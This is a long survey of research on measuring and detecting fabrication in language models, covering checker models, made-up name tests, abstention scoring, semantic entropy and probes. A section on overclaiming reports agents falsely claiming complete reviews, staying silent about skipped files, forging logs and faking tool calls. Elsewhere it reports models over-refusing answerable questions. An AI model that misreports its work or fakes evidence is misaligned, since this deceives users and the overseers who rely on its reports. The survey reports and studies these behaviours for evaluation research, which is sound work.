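With the new prompt, the model became more helpful, refusing less and leaving out less, but its unsupported additions nearly doubled. A developer who looked only at the first judge's flags, without the sorting, would have missed this increase, and the prompt would have seemed to reduce hallucination.

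Under the new prompt, 99 of the 132 sorted flags (75%) were contradictions or additions, which is higher than the precision of 0.36 to 0.57 that Ren gives for Lynx. Lynx may therefore have been more precise in some settings than that range suggests.

Even after sorting, the result is not a fabrication rate, because contradictions are factual errors and some unsupported additions may be sound medical knowledge.

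Because Lynx misses some failures, Ren made a second estimate. For each combination of model and prompt, Ren had GPT-5 read 50 answers that Lynx had passed, and used the results to estimate how many failures Lynx had missed overall. For Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model, the estimated failure rate under the most detailed prompt rose from 0.97% to 96.0%. Ren attributes the jump to the length of the model's answers. Longer answers contain more sound clinical detail that isn't in the passages, and GPT-5 counted that detail as unsupported.

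Ren rejects the higher figure for this reason and relies on the lower one. But GPT-5 used essentially the same standard for both, so the lower figure is low partly because Lynx did not flag the extra detail. Neither figure shows how much of that detail was invented. Finding out would require checking the additions against the wider medical literature, so the check would no longer use a closed reference.

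A closed reference can also be wrong or inconsistent. Ren traced 16 of the flags to guidelines in the app's own collection that contradicted themselves.

### Claims about the model's own work

Absence from a log is stronger evidence than absence from a document. If the log records every action an agent took and none of them opened a certain file, the agent didn't read that file, even if it guessed the contents correctly.

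In April 2025 Transluce, a research organization, published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models claim actions they never took. The paper also reports that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

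Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test this behavior. Agents had to review a set of files in tasks such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, and all the tools worked. A program then used the log to list the files that the agent had opened. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final report alongside that list and only had to decide whether the report claimed a complete review.

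The researchers ran 12 models a total of 1,140 times. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The table shows how agents reported those incomplete reviews, for three of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 (59%) | 0 | 25 |
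| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 (58%) | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 (10%) | 54 | 20 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 409 (53%) | 213 | 152 |

Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, which gives a rate of 80.4%. By that measure Claude Opus 5 was the best of the 12 models, at 59%, while Grok-4.6 was at 76%. A non-fabrication check would reverse the order of these two, because staying silent about an unread file is not fabrication, and Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review far less often than any other model. A developer would want both figures, since a user who assumes that silence means the work is finished would be misled by silence as well as by a false claim.

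The test credits an agent with reading a file if a single line found only in that file appeared in its tool results. Among the runs that got credit for every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. An agent that skimmed every file and claimed to have read them all in full would pass, so the test probably undercounts false claims. But the researchers designed the tasks to be long and demanding, so the rates don't apply to everyday requests. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the comparison between companies may not be fair.

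The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Someone who relied on a false report would have had no reason to check the files again.

Delegation makes the record harder to follow. Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of a model, so the checker has to include the subagents' logs. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate, more runs covered every file, but agents still claimed a complete review in 50.3% of the runs that did not.

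AI companies now look for this behavior. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, the safety reports published with the models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work. After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models later tested in OverclaimBench still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

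Agents also misreport their work outside tests. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. This percentage doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a travel-booking task that reported on web pages its tools had never returned, then took real actions based on those pages. According to the paper, a false "I redacted it" can hide that private data was sent unprotected.

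Some agents also forge the evidence. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, counts 86 incidents in which an agent claimed an action without evidence and 53 in which it produced fake evidence, such as terminal logs. The study calls only the second group "fabrication", though claiming an action that never happened is also fabrication in the narrow sense. In one incident, an agent that had caused a crash invented a history of code changes that deflected the blame.

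The log of an agent's actions has to come from software that the agent can't alter, because a checker who relies on a faked history is checking one invention against another. Smyth and colleagues cite a review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

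### When a correct answer hides an invented step

Scoring the final answer can't catch an invented step if the answer would have been the same without it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this with agents that look up patients and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. The study created 416 faulty runs by copying 193 correct runs and planting one error in each copy. In 60 of the faulty runs, Ghafouri deleted an order that the agent should have placed but kept the report that the agent had placed it. The final answer was identical to the one in the correct run in 72% of these cases.

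Six models acted as judges. Ghafouri measured how well they told a faulty run from its original by subtracting the share of correct runs they flagged from the share of faulty runs they flagged:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A judge that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. A judge that sees only the final answer also has an expected score of 0 when the planted error leaves that answer unchanged, because the correct and faulty runs give it the same text. The measured score was −0.01. The judges still flagged 56% of the correct runs, so anyone who looked only at how many faulty runs they caught would have thought them fairly good.

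When the judges could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record system's responses, discrimination rose to 0.75. The responses mattered a lot because a judge can't tell whether an agent misreported a lab value without seeing the value the system returned. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made judges worse at catching misreported values.

A simple program detected false reports of completed orders better than the judges did. It compared the orders the agent claimed with those in the log and caught all 60 false reports, while the judges caught 80% on average. This perfect record slightly overstates the program's accuracy because Ghafouri had also used it to select the correct runs, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. The program caught 70% of misreported lab values, which are factual errors rather than inventions, and the judges caught 49%. Of 40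 "safe" verdicts reviewed, nine came with explanations stating that the value contradicted the record.

The test's original grader also caught all 60 false reports, because it checks the orders themselves. But it accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a lab check that should have come before an order, because the order was still correct. If an agent skipped the check and then wrote that it had looked at the patient's potassium, the grader would also miss that invented step.

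The same thing can happen in legal reasoning. An agent might choose the right answer to an exam question but justify it with an article of law that does not exist, and it would still get full marks if graded only against an answer key.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for errors of this kind with 3,414 questions on Chinese law. The judge reads the whole trajectory, including the final answer, the reasoning before it, the agent's memory and its tool results. It checks for 27 types of error in seven groups, using a separate prompt for each group, and marks the passage where each error occurs.

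Zhou and colleagues found what they call a "Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason" effect. On average, 68% of correct answers to objective questions had at least one error about the law or the facts in the trajectory, and 37% had at least one error in how the agent had worked, such as misreading a search result. The second figure ranged from 7% to 85%, depending on the model and the software that ran it.

These figures don't show how often a correct answer contains invented content. Only two of the 27 types are plainly inventions: non-existent statutes or cases, and made-up facts about the case at hand. The others include citing the wrong paragraph, missing an exception and reaching a conclusion too early. The questions were also unusually hard. For closed-ended questions without an expert-written rubric, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on every attempt.

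The category for errors about law and facts has 19 types, which also gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged each type 5% of the time, all 19 types applied, and the false alarms were independent, it would find at least one error in 62% of flawless trajectories. The judge may well be more accurate, but a rate of 68% is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's false-alarm rate for each type. Since the judge already records the type and location of every error, Zhou and colleagues could report the two kinds of invention separately and have lawyers check a sample of the flagged passages.

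## Asking about things that do not exist

A tester can ask a model a question that has no true answer instead of searching its ordinary output for inventions. If the tester makes up a medicine and asks for its side effects, any the model lists are invented, and no search of the medical literature is needed to confirm this. Similarly, a tester can delete a fact from a document and then ask the model for it. Supplying the missing fact counts as invention, even if the model guesses correctly. In both tests, the model should abstain.

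### Making up the names

A made-up name has to look real without belonging to anything. For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names by swapping words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produced names such as *Penapis lusitanica*. They checked the results against the databases that had supplied the real names. They also used language models to invent businesses, events and products. Models often recognize their own inventions as fictional, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers then searched the web to check that nothing of that name existed.

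As with citations, the index can be incomplete. The species database had about 145,000 records, but biologists have named well over a million species, so a swapped name could occasionally belong to a real species missing from the database.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 names by blending words from real terms and recombining parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and a list of historical events yielded a "Battle for Wagner". They searched for each name in a collection of web pages, books and academic papers containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and dropped any that appeared. The collection ends in 2023, so the search could miss real things named later.

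A phrase can also be missing from the collection and still make sense. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is one of the made-up medical terms, but levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model could sensibly explain the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. Jung and Gonen would count that answer as a hallucination because they treat any information about a non-existent concept as one.

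How realistic a name looks probably affects the result. *Understanding Fabrication*, from the German infection research center Helmholtz HZI, describes a test of this that uses 200 invented names for bacterial strains. They range from playful English names like "Crimson Horizon" to "Luminaricella splendens", which follows the rules of bacterial naming. The tester asks the same questions about every name to find how realistic it has to be before a model starts describing the organism. In HalluLens, GPT-4o accepted 66% of the swapped scientific and medical names but only 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products. This fits the idea, although the two groups differed in subject as well as realism.

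The wording of the question matters too. Jung and Gonen asked whether each thing existed, and also asked questions that assumed it did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, wrongly treated 4% of the made-up terms as real when asked whether they existed. It gave an answer for 55% when asked what they meant, and for 73% when asked about a place, such as where something was discovered. A developer who asked only whether the terms existed would conclude that the model rarely treats made-up terms as real.

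### Scoring an abstention

The judge's task is simpler here than in most fabrication checks, because it only has to decide whether the answer treats the nonexistent thing as real, not which facts are true. Bang and colleagues use the term "false acceptance rate" for the share of answers that do. Jung and Gonen report the share of answers that don't abstain. On 120 responses, their judge agreed with four people at least as well as those people agreed with one another.

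A model can abstain and invent in the same answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that had counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained false or invented claims about related subjects. For example, a model might correctly write that it has never heard of a certain festival, then suggest a similar one that doesn't exist either, and the answer would still be scored as a success.

Other answers express doubt but fulfil the request anyway. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with coding requests, some of which named plausible things that don't exist. In the three models that hallucinated least, 29% of the hallucinations came with a warning that something was wrong, compared with 4% in the two oldest models. Whether these answers count as fabrication depends on how the criterion treats doubt. In 18% of the hallucinations about plausible non-existent things, the model wrote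 ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. Looking up the functions in a package index would not expose the invention, because they all exist.

### The control for refusing everything

A model that declined every request would get a perfect score on questions about made-up names, so the tester also needs questions with real answers. HalluLens has two sets of these in addition to its questions about non-existent things. One has 5,000 short questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. The other has 250 requests for at least a paragraph on better-known Wikipedia subjects, and a program checks each claim in the answers against Wikipedia.

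Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all now old. The table shows six, with each model's rank among the 13 in brackets. A rank of 1st means the highest rate of correct answers or the lowest rate of accepted names.

| Model | Short questions answered correctly | Short questions refused | Non-existent things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.59% (1st) | 4.13% | 42.31% (10th) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.84% (2nd) | 20.01% | 40.82% (8th) |
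| Llama-3.1-405B | 31.62% (3rd) | 56.77% | 6.88% (1st) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.24% (6th) | 1.05% | 83.49% (12th) |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 18.96% (7th) | 56.68% | 36.94% (5th) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73% (13th) | 83.09% | 13.18% (2nd) |

The models' ranking by correct answers is almost unrelated to their ranking by how often they accepted things that do not exist. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers but accepted more than four in ten of the non-existent things, while the model with the fewest correct answers accepted the second-fewest. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation is about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

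How readily a model refuses explains much of this. Llama-3.1-405B declined more than half of the short questions, all of which had answers. The models that refused the most real questions also tended to accept the fewest non-existent things (rank correlation 0.82). A low acceptance rate may therefore show only that a model is cautious about everything.

Caution doesn't fully explain Llama-3.1-405B's refusals, though. When it did answer a short question, it was wrong 27% of the time, the lowest rate of all 13 models, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. It may have been declining questions it would have got wrong. It also refused only 9% of the requests about better-known subjects. Llama-3.1-8B's behavior looks more like plain over-refusal, since it declined 83% of the short questions and still got 48% of the rest wrong.

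The choice of control can even change which model scores higher. One way to allow for caution is to subtract the share of real questions a model refused from the share of non-existent things it declined to describe. GPT-4o leads Llama-3.1-405B by 54 points to 36 when the short questions are the control, but trails it by 58 to 84 when the longer requests are. Neither control is a close match, because the short questions ask for a single detail and the longer requests avoid obscure subjects. A fairer test would ask the same question about an invented beetle and an equally obscure real one.

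### Facts that no document contains

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used made-up questions to test how 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answer from supplied documents. Roig works for the AI company Kamiwaza AI. In the method, called RIKER, a program fills a database with facts about a simulated world, then uses templates to write documents from it. Because the program has a complete list of what the documents contain, it can score the answers without a judge.

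Some questions ask about people or things that appear in no document, and others ask for a detail that a particular document leaves out. Roig counts wrong answers to these questions as fabrication. Ordinary questions, whose answers are in a single document, are the control.

Given 32,000 tokens of documents (very roughly 24,000 words), the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions, and the median model fabricated answers to about 25%. These are best-case figures, because Roig used each model's rate at the settings where it fabricated least.

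Fabrication rates usually rose with document length. The lowest rate was 3.19% at 128,000 tokens and 10.25% at 200,000. Part of that increase comes from a change in the models tested, since only 11 could handle the longest documents and GLM 4.5 was not among them. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B had the lowest rate at 200,000 tokens, up from 7% at the shortest length. GLM 4.6 also started at 7% but reached 70%.

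Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are "distinct, weakly correlated properties". For example, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the ordinary questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3% of the unanswerable questions, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for 50%.

Across all 35 models, the rank correlation between finding facts and resisting invention is about 0.80, which is too high to call "weakly correlated". It is that high mainly because the weakest models are bad at both. Among the 15 models that found more than 90% of the facts, the correlation falls to about 0.27. A company would normally choose from these 15, and among them a high score for finding facts is a poor guide to how often a model will invent them.

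### Four kinds of unanswerable question

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested whether a model that handles one kind of unanswerable question also handles others. They wrote 3,000 questions, divided equally among four types:

- invented people, places, organizations, concepts and works
- real events that happened after the model's training data ended
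- true but very obscure facts
- documents with the requested value blacked out

They specified their analysis in advance and ran it on 14 models in August 2026. A program sorted each answer into one of four groups: abstaining, hedged, confidently correct or confidently wrong. The overall score is

0.30 × share of answers that abstain or hedge + 0.45 × share that are not confidently wrong + 0.25 × calibration

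The calibration term covers only unhedged answers. The researchers gave the middle term the most weight because they consider a confident falsehood the most harmful result. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

Models that did well on invented things also did well on recent events (r = 0.95) and obscure facts (r = 0.91). Their scores on the blacked-out documents showed no clear relation to their scores on the other three tests. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things but eleventh on documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things and first on documents. Scores varied less on the documents, which would weaken any correlation, and 14 models are too few to show that the skills are separate. Still, a company that plans to use a model on its own documents shouldn't rely on a test with made-up names.

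Documents also allow a closely matched control, because the tester can put the missing value back. Şenol and colleagues did this for 259 questions, asking each one with and without the value. In 95.8% of the pairs, the model declined to answer when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was present, so the good results on documents can't be explained by refusing everything. The other three types had no such control, so some of the high scores on invented things may come from excessive caution.

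Two people labeled a sample of 560 answers, and the program that sorted the answers agreed only moderately with the final human labels (kappa of 0.41 for the four groups). It was better at identifying answers in which the model held back (0.67), but it undercounted them. When the researchers recalculated the sample's scores from the human labels, no model moved more than three places in the ranking, so the order of the models is more reliable than their exact scores.

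### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A model that answers every question usually scores higher on an ordinary benchmark than one that admits what it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason hallucination persists. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess, and it should still guess if the chance is only 1%.

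Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They don't think adding more hallucination tests would solve the problem, because developers would still tune their models to do well on the main benchmarks. They want those benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than t sure, a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

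p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

In the HalluLens results, GPT-4o got about 53 of every 100 short questions right and 43 wrong, while Llama-3.1-405B got about 32 right and 12 wrong. GPT-4o is far ahead on accuracy, but with t at 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, it would score about 9 points to Llama's 20. Neither model was told about a penalty, however, and GPT-4o might have declined more questions if it had been.

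Two models can also have the same accuracy but hallucinate at different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about real things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an answer that matched the subject's description 38.8% of the time. Gemma-2-9B hallucinated in 58.7% of its answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 30%, because Llama-3.1-8B abstained more often. The drawback of abstaining is that questions go unanswered, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in the same test.

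Training experiments support the idea that rewards affect how often a model guesses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that treated expressing uncertainty as favorably as answering correctly. On one set of questions, the model then abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%, though the total number of correct answers fell slightly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could cut wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. These experiments changed the training reward directly, so they don't show how much benchmark scores influence how companies train their models.

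Kalai and colleagues' argument covers all confident errors, including a wrong birthday for a real person, but it applies especially to fabrication. A guess about a made-up medicine can never be right, but ordinary benchmarks contain no made-up medicines, so a model loses no points on them for always answering.

### From trick questions to ordinary requests

In these tests, the user supplies the false name and the model accepts it. But much of the fabrication that causes trouble starts with the model, as when it adds a certificate to a résumé without being asked. So a model could learn to distrust unfamiliar names and still embellish résumés.

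The best evidence that the tests predict behavior beyond invented names comes from real but rare subjects. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer questions about made-up names with how often they declined for real names that appeared no more than 15 times in the study's text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, the correlation was 0.755, compared with 0.322 for common subjects. Models thus treat a rare real disease much as they treat an invented one. But the comparison doesn't measure how often models make something up when they do answer.

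The longer requests in HalluLens are closer to ordinary use. Models that accepted fewer non-existent things tended to have a higher share of claims supported by Wikipedia in their answers to these requests, with a rank correlation of 0.48. With 13 models, this correlation could be due to chance, and the unsupported claims include ordinary errors as well as inventions.

Web search can also make a model respond differently to made-up names than to rare real subjects. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain on made-up names, probably because the search finds nothing. Search helps less with a rare real subject, where it may return a few pages and the model may still make up the missing details.

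*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a failure that a test with made-up names would probably miss. Researchers planted absurd phrases in real documents and asked a model to find them. When the model had to check a large batch at once, it reported a "telepathic squirrel" and a "flying pancake", along with page numbers and the supposed original text. Neither phrase was in any of the documents. The documents did contain other planted phrases, so the request was legitimate and included no false name for the model to detect.

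## Detecting invention from the model's own behaviour

A tester who has no source to consult can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. For example, a model might give Vienna as the birthplace of a little-known chemist. If it gives Vienna nine more times, it has probably retained something about the chemist, but if it gives Prague and Budapest nearly as often, it is probably guessing.

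### Measuring the spread of answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement with three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in their main tests), with enough randomness in its choice of words that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Vienna" and "The chemist was born in Vienna" count as the same answer. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes these comparisons.
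3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate how evenly the total is spread over the groups.

If p(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = − Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

with the sum taken over all the groups. Some companies don't reveal the probabilities that their models assign to words. In that case p(c) can simply be the share of answers in the group, which worked about as well.

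Suppose the ten answers are Vienna four times, Prague three times and Budapest three times. The entropy is −(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten. Ten identical answers would give 0, even if that answer is false.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering subjects such as trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. Semantic entropy ranked a random wrong answer as less certain than a random correct one 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the exact wording did so only 69% of the time, because it treats two phrasings of the same answer as a disagreement. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave the right ranking 70% of the time.

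### Guessing and inventing

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats from its training data, false answers that training rewarded, and systematic failures of reasoning.

This roughly tracks the difference between inventing and misremembering. A model that has learned a wrong birthplace will usually repeat it, while one that has learned no birthplace may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy is therefore evidence about where an answer came from, which is the criterion in the origin definition of fabrication. It would flag the guess about Vienna even if Vienna were correct.

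When a model's answers to the same question vary, the model is probably guessing, but the variation is much weaker evidence about whether the things in an answer exist. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. Asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes names G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. The model seems to be guessing, but the drug and both mutations are real, so the wrong answer is a factual error rather than an invention.

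Researchers use the word "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that recur however the question is phrased, and use "semantic illusion" for wrong answers that an equivalent phrasing corrects. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead follows the earlier usage and treats confabulation in short answers as another name for fabrication.

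### Where resampling fails

A model can invent the same thing every time. If asked for the side effects of a made-up medicine, it might always list nausea and headache, because many real medicines cause them. The entropy would be close to 0, as it would be for a real medicine the model had learned about. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors that stay the same across samples "stubborn hallucinations" and notes that methods that look for inconsistency miss them. A falsehood learned from planted papers, such as bixonimania, could be just as stable.

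True answers can also vary. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The program put these in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, and so it wrongly predicted a confabulation. A prompt with many correct answers, such as "Name a French city", could produce ten different true answers and so the maximum entropy.

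Long texts need extra steps because two versions can differ even when neither is invented. If a model writes someone's biography twice, for example, one version may begin with her family and the other with her profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

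This method predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it requires many additional answers. A biography with seven claims and two questions per claim would need 42. The researchers also labeled the claims only as true or false, so a wrong birth year counted the same as an invented award.

### What happens when a model recognizes a name

If a model's internal activity showed that it had no information about a subject, a checker wouldn't need to question it repeatedly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts people can interpret.

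One group of features leads the model to say that it can't answer, and this group seems to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar people and topics and suppress the "can't answer" group. To test this account, the researchers strengthened or weakened the features that mark a known answer and watched what the model did.

| Request | Normal response | Change to the "known answer" features | Result |
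|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport (an unfamiliar name) | Declines | Strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes suggests that the answer is uncertain |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher | Declines | Strengthened | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Names a famous paper he didn't write | Weakened | Eventually declines |

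The Karpathy case is the most useful for understanding fabrication because the model made the mistake without any interference. His name activated some of the "known answer" features, less strongly than Jordan's did, and this apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. A test with made-up names could miss this failure because an unfamiliar name leaves the default refusal in place.

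However, the paper the model named is real, so its answer was a factual error. If the model had made up a title, the same features might well have been responsible. They indicate whether the model treats a subject as familiar, which doesn't determine whether a wrong answer will contain an invented item or a misplaced real one.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals for known and unknown entities in a base model, one not yet trained as a chatbot. Changing these signals affected how often the chat version refused to answer, so the chat training had probably adapted an existing mechanism.

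Neither study provides a ready-made detector. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present case studies from one model, not error rates.

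### Probes trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its output is wrong. Researchers collect outputs, label them as right or wrong, and train the probe to tell the two apart. A trained probe adds little computation to generating an answer, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

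*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes to classify each entity in a long answer as supported or hallucinated. This is closer to a non-fabrication check than a single verdict on the whole answer, because it identifies particular items. But the test also includes short trivia questions, where the probe scores only the entity given as the answer. A real person given as a wrong answer would presumably count as hallucinated, just as an invented person would.

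Probes tend to work less well on questions unlike those they learned from. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, tried 130 probe designs. The best results reached an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1 on the HaluEval benchmark. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. The probes didn't generalise to other benchmarks, and training on two benchmarks in turn helped only in some cases. When Preiß used them to find the exact words that were wrong in longer texts, accuracy reached 96%, but they failed to mark the false passages precisely. Most of the words were correct, so a probe could score highly while missing many of the false ones.

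A probe may also detect something other than falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides false answers by whether they draw on associations the model has learned. If a model says that Marie Curie was born in Paris, the paper would call the answer an associated hallucination, because it draws on her real association with the city, where she worked. If the model says Lisbon, to which she has no strong connection, the answer would be an unassociated hallucination.

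According to the paper, associated hallucinations involve much the same internal recall as true answers. Existing detectors, which rely on internal activity, had trouble telling these hallucinations from true answers. For a LLaMA model, the detectors' AUROC (the ranking measure on which semantic entropy reached 0.79) was between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did better on unassociated hallucinations.

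Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating invention from misremembering, and it suggests that internal signals are better at detecting guesses. It still doesn't separate fabrication from factual error in the narrow sense, because Paris and Lisbon are both wrong details about a real event, Curie's birth.

Internal signals can also respond to faults unrelated to truth. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) examined scores calculated from the shape of a model's internal activity. The best reached an AUROC of 0.92 on severe errors in math, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. But the scores also reacted strongly to answers that were irrelevant, incoherent or incomplete, so a developer who saw a high score would not know which fault had caused it.

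### How the methods compare in 2026

Studies of these methods often use different models and questions, which makes their results hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four open-weight models in the Llama and Qwen families. The questions came from 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to summarization and code.

The table gives AUROC as a percentage for six of the methods, averaged over the four models. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat consistently.

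| Method | What it uses | All 17 datasets | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate of its confidence | 60.8 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between repeated answers | 65.5 | 85.7 | 66.6 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings in repeated answers | 59.9 | 73.2 | 57.0 |
| Perplexity | Probability of the words in one answer | 68.2 | 82.0 | 62.4 |
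| SAPLMA | Probe on internal activations | 75.5 | 86.6 | 78.2 |
| MIND | Probe on internal activations | 75.3 | 87.7 | 77.2 |

Semantic entropy did worst overall, and on TruthfulQA it was only slightly better than guessing. That low score is consistent with the limits Farquhar and colleagues described for the method. But every method in the table did worse on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, and the TruthfulQA test was small, with 154 answers for one model. For that model, the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT-NLI runs from 57 to 76.

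Conditions were also somewhat less favourable to semantic entropy than in the original study. Li and colleagues used five repeated answers instead of ten and a different model to group them. Many of their tasks, such as writing code, produce answers that are hard to group by meaning. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, semantic entropy scored between 71 and 79 depending on the model, fairly close to the original result of 79.

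The comparison favors SAPLMA, because Li and colleagues trained it on labeled answers from the same dataset they tested it on. A company checking answers to unfamiliar questions wouldn't have that advantage. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simpler probe did worse when its training questions came from another dataset. But labels may not explain the whole lead, since MIND, which Li and colleagues class as unsupervised, did about as well.

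These results weaken Farquhar and colleagues' argument that arbitrary answers, or guesses, are a principal category of error. Their evidence was that semantic entropy beat a trained probe that could in principle detect errors of every kind. In OpenHalDet the better probes beat semantic entropy, so the earlier result may be partly due to a weak probe.

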